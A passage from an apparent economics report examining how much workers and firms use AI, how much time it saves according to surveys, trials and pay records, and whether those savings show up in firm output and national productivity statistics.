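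For these reasons, the table doesn't show that Europeans use AI more than Americans. *Mind the Gap* (Deming, Fuchs-Schündeln and Jessen, 2026) combines surveys of workers and firms in the United States and Europe and finds large gaps in adoption, both between the two and within Europe. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explain an important part of these gaps. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

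Daily use is less open to interpretation, and the American surveys' figures for it are closer together. Gallup's figure for autumn 2025 was 12%, the same as the RPS figure Allen gave for the end of that year.

People are not very good at judging how much others use AI. Respondents to the ECB's survey expected 46% of workers in their industry to be using it in five years, according to iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), although by the ECB's count a larger share already does.

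### Most of the saved hours go to a few workers

The time AI saves varies widely among workers. In the Northeastern survey, 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

These figures also give a minimum for the total time saved. Among 100 workers, nine save at least eight hours each and another 24 save at least one hour each. That adds up to at least 96 hours (9 × 8 + 24 × 1), or 2.4% of the 4,000 hours that 100 full-time workers work in a week. The true figure must be higher, because workers are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their range. Even this minimum is above the RPS estimate of 2.2%, perhaps because the RPS puts everyone who saves more than four hours in one group.

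The ECB's estimate of the time saved is higher, at about 3.8% of working hours. The median user in its survey saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of median working time, and 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it. Multiplying these percentages gives 3.8%, but this assumes that every user who saves time saves the median amount. Since a small number of people report very large savings, the average is probably higher than the median, and the total higher than 3.8%.

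Programming seems to be an important source of the largest time savings. Workers in the ECB survey who use AI to write or debug code report saving almost eight hours a week, though only about 8% of workers use it for that. Research, writing and editing are far more common uses but save much less time.

People who use AI more often tend to save more time. In the November 2024 round of the RPS, 33.5% of daily users of generative AI saved at least four hours that week, compared with about one in ten of those who used it on a single day and 20.5% of everyone who used it that week (ITIF, 2025).

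The gains look even more concentrated in money than in hours. When Lazer and colleagues used household income to value each saved hour, the 10% of workers with the most valuable savings accounted for 68% of the total value. Household income is a rough measure of a worker's own wage because it can include a partner's pay. But better-paid workers seem to save more hours, and each hour is worth more to an employer.

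### Education, income and industry

In the Northeastern survey, workers with graduate degrees are about three times as likely to save time with AI as those with only a high school education. The gap between workers from high-income and low-income households is almost as large.

| Group | Workers who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
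| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality or service | 20% |

About 59% of workers with graduate degrees save an hour or more a week by using AI, compared with 20% of high school graduates, mostly because more of them use it at all. At least once a month, 74% of workers with graduate degrees use AI for work, compared with 30% of high school graduates. Among those users, about 80% of workers with graduate degrees and 67% of high school graduates save at least an hour a week. If 74% of high school graduates used AI and the same 67% of users saved that much time, about half of all high school graduates would do so, closing roughly three-quarters of the gap.

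That may be optimistic, because many people who don't use AI have jobs in which it would help less. But the ECB's data show a similar pattern. Adoption is 61% among highly educated workers and 37% among less educated workers, while users in every demographic group use AI 2.5 to 2.9 days a week.

In the Northeastern survey, men are more likely than women to save time (38% against 27%), and workers aged 25 to 44 are more likely to do so than older or younger workers. At 25%, workers aged 18 to 24 are slightly less likely to save time than those aged 45 to 64, perhaps because junior staff have less freedom to change how they do their work.

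Differences between occupations are larger still. Equitable Growth reports adoption rates of 87% for computer research scientists and 5% for animal caretakers. Researchers would expect 61% of medical secretaries to use AI based on the tasks in their jobs, but only 17% do, probably because they handle private records. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the expected share.

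Estimates of hours for single occupations are less reliable. According to Bick and colleagues, the share of work hours assisted by AI among life, physical and social scientists rose from 3.2% to 12.7% in two quarters, then fell to 10.1%. Each round of the RPS has only about 5,000 respondents, and few are scientists, so much of this movement is probably noise.

Training may also help workers save time with AI. Among AI users whose employer gave them formal training, 83% save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without it. However, employers may be more likely to train the people whose jobs suit AI best, so the whole difference can't be attributed to training. Training also won't reach everyone, since 41% of workers told the ECB that they were not interested in using AI, and about a third of non-users said AI was irrelevant to their current tasks.

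### Can people judge their own time savings?

A worker asked how much time AI saved her last week knows roughly how long her tasks took with AI, but she has to guess how long they would have taken without it. Researchers can check such guesses with trials that time workers directly, but not with surveys.

People's estimates of how much time AI saves them could be too low or too high. They may overlook small savings, as Poleg points out, especially once AI has become a normal part of the job. They may also remember how quickly the first draft appeared but forget the time they spent rewriting a prompt or checking an answer.

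The question can also inflate reported time savings. Suppose a manager asks AI to summarise a 60-page document that she would otherwise have left unread. Doing "the same work" without AI would have taken her two hours, so she can truthfully report saving two hours, even though her week is no shorter. The summary may be worth much less than two hours of her time.

A worker also sees only how AI affects her own time. If she uses AI to write a long memo in ten minutes and five colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes reading it, she has saved time, but her employer may have lost some. The colleagues might not think to subtract their extra reading time from the benefits of AI.

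The survey answers still follow a plausible pattern. Frequent users report saving more time than occasional users, and people who use AI for code report saving more than people who use it for research or writing, as one would expect if workers had a reasonable sense of how useful AI was to them. The surveys are therefore more reliable about who saves the most time than about how much they save. The American and European results are consistent with savings of 2% to 4% of all working hours, but they would all be too high if workers in general tend to overestimate their savings.

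### What workers do with the time

In June 2026, 56% of AI users in the ECB's survey said they completed more work with AI, and 47% said the quality of their work had improved, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. Those who saw no increase in their output most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting the results.

Frequent AI users told Gallup that they spend less time writing and searching for information, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

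Workers distinguish between saving time and producing more. In the Northeastern survey, almost three-quarters of AI users save at least an hour a week (33 ÷ 45), but only 51% say that AI is making people who do their kind of work more productive. Some may be using the time to improve their work or finish earlier, and others may doubt that AI makes their colleagues more productive.

Workers do not always get to choose how to use the time AI saves them. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Employers who push staff to produce more may also push them to use AI, so widespread use doesn't necessarily cause the higher expectations. But if an employer raises targets as soon as AI makes a task quicker, a worker can save several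 hours a week on existing tasks and still work the same hours.

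## How many firms use AI, and in how many parts of the business

About a quarter of American businesses with employees now use AI, according to the US Census Bureau. Surveys of executives put adoption at about 70% or higher. Part of the gap comes from weighting firms by number of employees, but the wording of the question and who answers it also matter a lot.

### A survey of 1.2 million businesses

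The lower figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Each year the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year, according to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The questions take about nine minutes to answer and cover subjects such as revenue, hiring and prices as well as AI.

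The sample includes most kinds of employer outside farming. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists the main exclusions, such as government agencies, religious organisations and railways. Answering is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses responded in the winter of 2025–26. The Census Bureau adjusts the results for differences in response by state, industry and size, but it can't adjust for how firms feel about technology. A result of 18% would mean a true rate of about 10% if firms that use AI were twice as likely to reply as other firms, or about 31% if they were half as likely.

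Since September 2023, the Census Bureau has asked businesses in the survey whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. At first the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which was meant to leave out simple tasks like drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that adoption under that wording rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%.

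Nearly all of that jump must come from the new wording. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, which gave firms some time to adopt AI. But adoption had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or an average of less than half a point every six weeks.

Allen found that with the new wording, reported adoption rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing. The old question already covered a consultant who drafts a report with AI, because the report is part of the service she sells. A factory that uses AI only to write its adverts would count only under the new question.

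### From 17% to 25% in a year

AI adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It has risen faster since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which lists every result under the new wording, shows the rate rising from 17.3% to 19.8% in the 22 weeks to 19 April 2026, and then to 24.6% in the next 24 weeks.

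The Census Bureau then changed the question again. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, to comply with an executive order, the bureau has asked since 19 October 2026 about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name could have confused some firms, and the new list of examples, which mentions marketing and coding, could have prompted others to say yes. The first two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, were close to the last one under the old name, so neither effect is visible yet.

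Large firms use AI most. In the survey that closed on 3 May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Until then, adoption had grown significantly only among firms with at least 20 employees. The smallest firms seem to have started catching up over the summer. Across the six surveys to early October, Willison found average rates of 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine and 40.7% for those with 250 or more. The smallest firms may be slightly ahead of the next group because more of them are young, and younger firms tend to use AI more.

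Industries differ by at least as much. In the May survey, AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Use can also vary widely within a sector. Health care as a whole is slightly above the national average, but nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

### Mostly in three functions or fewer

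A firm counts as an AI user whether it uses AI throughout the business or has used it once for a minor task. To find out how widely AI was used within firms, the Census Bureau added more detailed questions about 15 business functions from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, and Bonney and colleagues analysed the results.

Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one function. Firms expected that share to reach 22% within six months, and it nearly did. Weighted by employment, the rate was 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was between 50% and 60%.

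Most adopters (57%) use AI in three business functions or fewer. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Since adopters are 18% of firms, about 9% of all firms use AI in sales and marketing. AI is least common in distribution, production and sourcing. Sourcing would include reordering oat milk, so software that places a shop's orders is still unusual, at least among the systems that firms think of as AI.

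In the same survey, workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, which employ 41% of the workforce covered. Since 18% of firms report using AI in a business function, at least 5% must have workers who use AI even though the firm reports none in any function. Other firms use AI in a business function but not in workers' tasks, for example when it runs inside the company's systems and no employee works with it directly.

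The most common tasks for generative AI are writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Just as most firms use AI in only a few business functions, most (65%) use it for three tasks or fewer.

Among firms that use AI, 66% say it only helps workers with their tasks and does not replace any. *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (Jarmin, 2026) reports that about a quarter use it to replace some tasks. Of those, 71% have replaced only a small number. So about 7% of firms that use AI, or a little over 1% of all firms, have replaced more than a few tasks.

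Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment, and about as many reported an increase. Reductions were more common among firms that used AI in more functions or had invested more in changing how they operate. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted for those two factors, using AI for more worker tasks was not significantly linked to job cuts. These results roughly fit the idea that chatbots help employees with their existing jobs, while firms redesign jobs only when they build AI into a whole function. Firms that use AI more widely also perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on it.

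### Why other surveys find 70% or more

Other surveys give far higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms actively use AI. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI.

In the town of nine two-person shops and one 200-worker warehouse, where only the warehouse used AI, weighting by employment raised the adoption rate from 10% to 92%. If three of the shopkeepers also used a chatbot to write adverts, the effect on these rates would depend on the survey question. The shopkeepers would say no if asked about AI in producing goods or services, and neither rate would change. If asked about AI in any business function, they would say yes, which would raise the share of firms using AI to 40% but the employment-weighted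 rate only to 94%, because the three shops have six workers between them.

The result also depends on who answers the survey. If a payroll clerk at the warehouse has never heard of its forecasting software and says it doesn't use AI, the share of firms using AI falls by ten percentage points, while the employment-weighted rate falls almost to zero.

| | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
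| Only the warehouse uses AI | 10% | 92% |
| Three shops also use it, and the question covers any function | 40% | 94% |
| As above, but the clerk says no for the warehouse | 30% | 3% |

Weighting raised the Census rate from 18% to 32%. This explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and the 78% found by the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives.

More recent figures point the same way. The next table combines Allen's breakdown of firms by size with Willison's averages to early October 2026.

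| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 41% |

If the rate for the smallest group is 23%, the employment-weighted rate is about 34%. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the weighted rate would be only 68%. So executives must be answering differently from the people who reply to the Census Bureau, even about firms of similar size.

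#### Do large firms under-report?

Some of the difference may come from the Census survey. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, and the published rate in effect counts them as non-users. Some firms may also think the survey is asking only about substantial use, since its question used to be narrower. The definition of AI probably doesn't explain the low Census figures, because the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines AI very broadly, including data analytics and voice recognition.

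Workers' survey answers suggest that the Census survey misses a lot of AI use in large firms. In November 2025, about 35% of American workers said they had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. According to the Census survey, firms whose workers use AI employ only 41% of the workforce. For both to be true, about 85% of the workers at those firms would have to use AI in a given week (35 ÷ 41). That is hard to believe, since the UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that an average of 30% of staff use AI at firms that have adopted it.

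The two American surveys cover slightly different groups. The workers' survey includes government employees, and its respondents may be unusually keen on AI. But the simplest explanation is that one person filling in a form for a company of 5,000 often doesn't know what colleagues do with chatbots.

This matters much less for the share of firms. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, the share of all firms would rise by only about half a percentage point, because so few firms are that large. In a business with three employees, whoever answers the survey probably knows whether anyone uses AI. The Census figure is therefore the best estimate of how many businesses use AI, while the executive surveys are probably closer to the share of people who work for a business that uses AI.

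#### Surveys of unusual firms

Some of the highest figures come from samples that barely resemble the economy as a whole. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that McKinsey's survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and that 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, though very few businesses are that large. The survey also counts an organisation as using AI if it does so regularly in just one function, so "nearly nine in ten" includes organisations where most departments have changed nothing.

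Payment records don't depend on who answers a survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses using Ramp, a platform for managing spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. This figure misses free tools and counts subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers already manage their spending with modern software, so they are probably more likely than the average firm to buy AI.

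### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In late December 2025, 25% of British businesses of all sizes were using AI, according to the Office for National Statistics release *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The US Census Bureau's figure for the same weeks was about 18%, but the two surveys used different questions. The British question covers current use, while the American one covers use in the previous two weeks.

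More recent British figures and the European Union's figures leave out firms with fewer than ten employees. Roughly a quarter of American firms with ten or more employees use AI.

| | Period | Firms using AI | Large firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (all employers) | Autumn 2026 | 25% | 41% |
| United Kingdom (10 or more employees) | 2026 | 35% | 49% |
| European Union (10 or more employees) | 2025 | 20% | |
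| Finland | Spring 2026 | 55% | 83% (100 or more employees) |
| Latvia | 2026 | 18.5% | 63% |

The share of British firms using AI has almost tripled from 12% in late 2023, but ONS found that adopters used an average of only 1.6 AI technologies, up from 1.4 over the same period. UKTN's *UK businesses ‘use AI to support staff, not replace them’* (2026) gives the 49% figure for firms with 250 or more employees.

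Another official survey, the UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), found much higher use among large British firms. Of those that handle digitised data, 82% used AI for at least one purpose. Nearly all large firms presumably handle such data, so excluding the others can't explain the 33-point gap between the two surveys. Among businesses of all sizes that handle digitised data, 41% used AI. Since 86% of businesses handle such data, at least 35% of all businesses used AI (0.41 × 0.86).

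In the European Union, 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up 6.5 points in a year, with national rates ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The EU figure is probably well out of date. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points in a year, and the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports a rise of 6.3 points. The share of firms using AI grew by about half in both countries. If it grew at the same rate across the EU, about 30% of firms would now use AI, though two small countries are a weak basis for this estimate.

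A European Commission survey published in October 2026 gives a higher figure, 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms. But that figure also counts firms using "algorithmic management", which includes digital systems for scheduling or monitoring staff that may not use AI. Most of the firms that used these tools described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

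## Whether time saved becomes measurable output

If American workers spent all the time they say AI saves them on equally productive work, the economy could produce about 1.3% more with the same workforce and equipment. But nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity at their firms, and a gain of 1.3% spread over several years is hard to detect in national statistics.

### From hours to output

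Economists often estimate what a new technology adds to the economy with a simple approximation, which comes from a result called Hulten's theorem:

Gain in economy-wide productivity ≈ share of costs affected × average cost saving on them

Suppose a translation agency spends 60% of its budget on staff and 40% on offices and computers. If AI lets the staff do the same work in 10% less time, the agency's costs fall by only 6% (0.60 × 10%), because it still spends the same amount on offices and computers.

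In the economy as a whole, labour makes up about 60% of costs, and workers in the RPS say AI saves 2.2% of their hours:

0.60 × 2.2% ≈ 1.3%

This assumes that every saved hour goes into equally productive work. If only half of those hours do, the gain is 0.60 × 1.1%, or about 0.7%. The other half may still benefit workers, for example as a free Friday afternoon, but GDP doesn't include free time.

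Other assumptions change the result too:

| Assumption | Every saved hour used | Half used |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% of hours saved, labour at 60% of costs | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Labour at 52.7% of costs | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Saved hours belong to people paid 30% more than average | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 3.8% of hours saved, as in the ECB's survey | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Firms add equipment to match the extra work | 2.2% | 1.1% |

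The 52.7% is labour's share of output in American business outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 30% is a guess, but better-paid workers do save more time, and the formula counts costs instead of hours. The last row applies only in the long run, because output per hour can't rise by the full 2.2% until firms whose staff get through more work have also added machines and floor space. None of the rows subtracts what firms pay for AI.

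These are totals since generative AI became available, so they aren't directly comparable to a year's growth. The share of working hours saved rose by 0.8 percentage points between late 2024 and May 2026. By the same formula, that adds about 0.5% to productivity over 18 months, or 0.3 percentage points a year.

It is hard to say whether "all" or "half" is closer to the truth. The average user saves just under two hours a week, or about 23 minutes a day, which may be too short and scattered to start anything new. In a department of 20 users, the savings add up to about 38 hours a week, nearly a full-time job. But to turn those hours into that much extra work, a manager would have to divide one person's tasks among the other 19.

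### Most executives see no effect yet

Senior executives can tell better than most of their staff whether a firm is producing more. Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee.

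Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. More than two-thirds used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. That leaves little time to discover what AI could do for the rest of the firm, though they can still read the firm's accounts.

If AI affected productivity at only 11% of firms, and those firms were of average size, they would need an average gain of about 12% to raise productivity across the economy by 1.3%. That seems too high. Either many other firms have made gains too small for their executives to notice, or much of the saved time is not turning into output.

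Small gains would be easy to miss. If a firm produces 1% more per employee because of AI but loses a large customer in the same year, the loss might hide the gain. Sales per employee could also stay flat if competitors all become faster and then cut their prices. Customers would get more for their money. That gain should eventually appear in national statistics, which adjust for prices, but not in any single firm's sales.

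The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. So about half of the expected gain in sales per employee would come from having fewer employees. American executives expect the largest productivity gain of the four countries, 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year.

American employees who were asked the same question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The two forecasts can't both be right about the average firm. Executives have more say over hiring, so their answer is probably the better guide to firms' plans. But AI may not be useful enough to justify those plans, and the forecasts are now about a year old.

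### Danish pay records

Pay records avoid the need to ask people to judge AI's effects. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys on chatbot use to Danish administrative records of earnings and hours. The first version, published in 2025, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to be useful, according to Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024.

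The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that over two years pay rises by 4.0% for accountants whose employers encourage chatbots and by 3.8% for accountants whose employers don't. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.2 percentage points. It doesn't matter if the first group earned more to begin with. The method fails, however, if the employers that encourage chatbots would have raised pay faster anyway, perhaps because their business was growing.

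Humlum and Vestergaard found minimal economic effects in the 2025 version of their paper and much the same in the 2026 version. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours, both for individual workers and for workplaces.

Work had changed more than pay. Most employers in these occupations had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Employers had also created new tasks, such as checking AI's output and fitting it into existing systems. Workers who adopted chatbots were moving into better-paid occupations, but too few had moved to affect average earnings.

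A 2% limit rules out a large effect, but probably not one as small as the time savings imply. The average American user saves about 5% of her work hours. If half of that became extra output, and her employer passed on a third of the value as higher pay, she would earn about 0.8% more. Pay is also an indirect measure of output, since an employer can keep the whole gain. And the records stop around the end of 2024, before many people used agents at work.

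### Timing software developers

The best-known trial that times people with and without AI is from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do real tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. METR (2026) reports in an update that tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

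The trial matters for the surveys because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. But the trial was small, and its developers knew their code unusually well, which left less for AI to add. They also used the tools of early 2025, so the trial is out of date as evidence of how much AI changes programmers' speed now.

METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the results suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. But METR considers the results unreliable because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to speed up most.

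A trial will underestimate the time AI saves if the developers who benefit most refuse to join. Suppose AI cuts task time by 50% for five developers and by 5% for another five. If only the second five join, the trial will measure a 5% saving, although the average across all ten is 27.5%.

Agents also make productivity harder to measure, because a developer can run several at once. Without AI, she might finish one task an hour. With three agents working in parallel, she might finish three tasks in 90 minutes. Each task takes 50% longer from start to finish, so a trial that times single tasks would record a slowdown, even though she now finishes two tasks an hour.

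METR has been changing its methods as a result. Its two trials therefore don't give a usable figure for today's speedup, but they give some reason to think the speedup changed quickly between early 2025 and early 2026.

### More code, but little more finished software

Even a reliable figure for one programmer's speed would not show how much more software her company produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows the work from the first lines of code to the finished product, using data from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams. The data cover about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

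They compared firms that adopted AI earlier with firms that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison is fair if the timing of adoption had little to do with how fast each firm was already growing. They argue that the timing often depended on things like how long security and legal approval took. This is plausible, but firms trying to grow quickly may also push for faster approval.

The study separates agents from coding assistants, which only suggest code as someone types:

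| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Saved changes to code | 9% | 20% |
| Code submitted for review | 5% (not significant) | 23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Chen and Stratton can rule out that agents increased finished output by more than 12%, well below the 30% increase in code. They also predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average, which suggests that the firms were not finishing larger pieces of work instead of more of them.

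The extra code got stuck in review, where one engineer checks another's work before it goes to customers. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

For example, if five programmers each write ten updates a week and two reviewers can each check 25, the team finishes 50. If AI then raises each programmer's output by 30%, to 13 updates, the programmers write 65 a week. The reviewers can still check only 50, so the team finishes no more than before.

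If one programmer spends two days a week reviewing, the team can write and check about 60 updates, 20% more than the roughly 50 it finished without AI. But if AI's code takes longer to check and each reviewer gets through only 20 updates, the original two reviewers finish 40, fewer than before. Moving more of the programmers' time into review would raise the total to about 55, 10% more than without AI.

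The study can't rule out a gain of up to 12% in finished software, which would still be large for a whole economy. Its data also end in March 2026, so firms that adopted agents that winter had little time to reorganize their teams.

### Why the gains can arrive late

Firms outside software have bottlenecks too. A law firm that drafts contracts faster may have to wait for a partner to approve them, and once the partner catches up, the firm may not have enough clients. Each fix exposes the next constraint, and some take much longer to remove than others. A firm can change a rota in a week but may need a year to retrain staff or find new customers.

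Redesigning work also takes time before it brings any benefit. Suppose an insurer takes ten experienced people off claims for three months to design a new process and teach it to everyone else. Their hours count as labour in the statistics, but the new process mostly doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls. It rises later, when the firm begins to benefit from the process. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, after the shape of the line on a chart.

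Something similar seems to have happened with computers. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s. Humlum and Vestergaard see a similar pattern in their own results. The comparison makes a delay plausible, but it can't show that a boom will follow, because a technology that never raised productivity much would look the same in its early years.

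Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, from trucking firms to hedge funds. The most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise roles and workplaces around AI. Some companies put one employee in charge of a whole process that had previously passed between several people. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes others that moved staff to work AI could not speed up, such as reviewing code, judging sales prospects and making strategic decisions.

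Companies also commonly used AI for smaller tasks. Of the about 100 examples of software built with AI that the researchers could classify, 80% automated tasks people had been doing by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or drafting meeting notes. Interviewees said that most uses of AI added value by raising output rather than cutting costs. About half of those uses sped up or extended existing work, and the rest improved products or created new ones. Surveys of time savings probably miss much of the value from improved and new products, because people can't report hours saved on something they wouldn't have made without AI.

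Reorganisation also met resistance. Faisal reports that when managers imposed automation, some employees feared for their jobs or suspected surveillance, including experts whose help the firm needed to make the new process work. Enthusiastic employees could also create extra work. At one company they flooded the IT team with AI-written requests. One employee sent seven pages of instructions, which presumably saved that employee some time but took IT staff time to read.

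Few companies described layoffs, but most said they were hiring less because of AI. Hiring less could let a firm benefit from scattered time savings without breaking up anyone's job. When an employee leaves, her colleagues take over her tasks and the firm doesn't replace her, so the firm gains only as fast as people leave.

All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. Companies that had tried AI and given up were unlikely to be among them, and Anthropic has a stake in the results. The interviews can show how firms get value from AI, but not how many do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bottleneck among Anthropic's own staff. Their output has risen as they adopted agents, but they can't read everything the agents produce.

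### Is AI visible in the national statistics?

Productivity, or output per hour, in American business outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 8 December. An annualised rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, only slightly above the average annual growth of 2.2% since 1947.

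Some people think AI has helped raise productivity growth, which has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found in records of earnings calls that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements with investors. But executives have reason to sound modern to investors, so this is weaker evidence than the anonymous survey in which nine in ten saw no effect.

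Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they conclude that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

The time AI saves workers can explain only a small part of the pickup in growth. An extra 0.8 percentage points a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 adds up to about 5.4% (0.8 × 6.75). Even if workers spent every hour AI saved them on more work, the 1.3% from the formula would explain only about a quarter of that. If they spent half of those hours on more work, it would explain about an eighth. The period of faster growth also includes almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

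AI could also be raising GDP through investment in data centres and the chips inside them, which Carollo and colleagues describe as climbing sharply. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses it to save time, so strong growth in a year of heavy construction is poor evidence that office workers are getting more done. Economists and policymakers expect the spending to lead to significant productivity gains, according to Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, but their expectation isn't evidence that those gains have happened.

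The statistics are also too imprecise to detect a small effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth for the year to the third quarter at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and revised it to 2.4% a few weeks later. That 0.3-point revision is as large as the entire yearly contribution that the formula implies for AI. In March, the Bureau had also cut its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. It left its output estimates unchanged, so measured productivity growth for the period rose.

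Differences between industries don't settle the question either. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year while productivity in business as a whole rose, roughly as one would expect if AI mainly helped office work. But manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2019, so the gap could exist without AI.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds that AI adoption and labour productivity were positively correlated across European countries between 2021 and 2025. Its fixed-effects regression controls for lasting differences between countries, such as Denmark's long-standing wealth, but a country whose firms are doing well may still buy more AI because it can afford to. The correlation was strongest for image recognition and process automation, which factories and back offices can use without any employee opening a chatbot, so we can learn little from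 the result about the hours that chatbot users save.

AI's effect would be much easier to see if time savings grew faster. They have been rising by about half a percentage point of working hours a year. If they rose by two points a year instead, and workers used all the saved time for work, AI would add about 1.2 points to annual productivity growth, half of the past year's total growth. Economists could probably see that within a few years, even after the revisions.

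## How much work is handed over to AI agents

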